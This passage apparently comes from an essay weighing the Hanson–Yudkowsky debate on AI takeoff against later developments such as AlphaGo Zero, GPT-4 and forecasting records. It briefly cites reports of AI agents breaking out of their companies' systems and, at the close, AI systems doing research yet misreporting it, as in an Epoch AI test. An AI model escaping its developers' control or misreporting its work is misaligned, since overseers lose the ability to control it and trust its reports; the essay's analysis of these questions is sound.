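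Hanson answered in "What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?" that computer scientists had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable addition but doubted that it was the last tool, or close to the last, that anyone would need for human-level AI. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about how much human expertise a machine requires. But AlphaGo Zero did not redesign its own learning method, and volunteers soon built an open version, Leela Zero, from DeepMind's published description. The case is therefore evidence that AI can learn rapidly, but not that it can recursively improve itself or give its developer a lasting lead.

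By 2021 Yudkowsky was telling Christiano that events had been more extreme, and further from Hanson's view, than even Yudkowsky had expected. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. A year after their book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* to AI agents that had broken out of their companies' systems and to hacking abilities that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" in its Mythos model. Hacking abilities that surprised the model's own developers fit Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden jumps, though human engineers and more computing produced them.

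Hanson has not conceded the main point. In "AI Risk, Again" (March 2023), he still regarded a local explosion as very unlikely because it requires many unusual assumptions to all be true. Summaries of the debate can make his record look worse than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change like the farming or industrial revolutions, but he also forecast an economy that would double every week to month. His worst error was putting human-level AI at least a century away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even forecasters with excellent records had underestimated the pace of progress.

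Another point against Yudkowsky is his 2013 prediction that programmers would probably not be able to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. Companies did roughly that by training larger networks on more data. On many tasks the networks went well beyond average ability before AI was contributing much to its own design, although recursion was supposed to explain how machines would get that far.

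Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how such systems would acquire their knowledge. Hanson had sympathized with Lenat's view that an AI needs vast knowledge, and the networks did need enormous amounts of human writing. But they learned from it by a general method, without anyone entering facts by hand, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a few powerful algorithms. The two men also did not anticipate that AIs could do useful research and still misreport it. In Epoch AI's test, a self-improving system that accepted its own results would have kept changes that had no effect.
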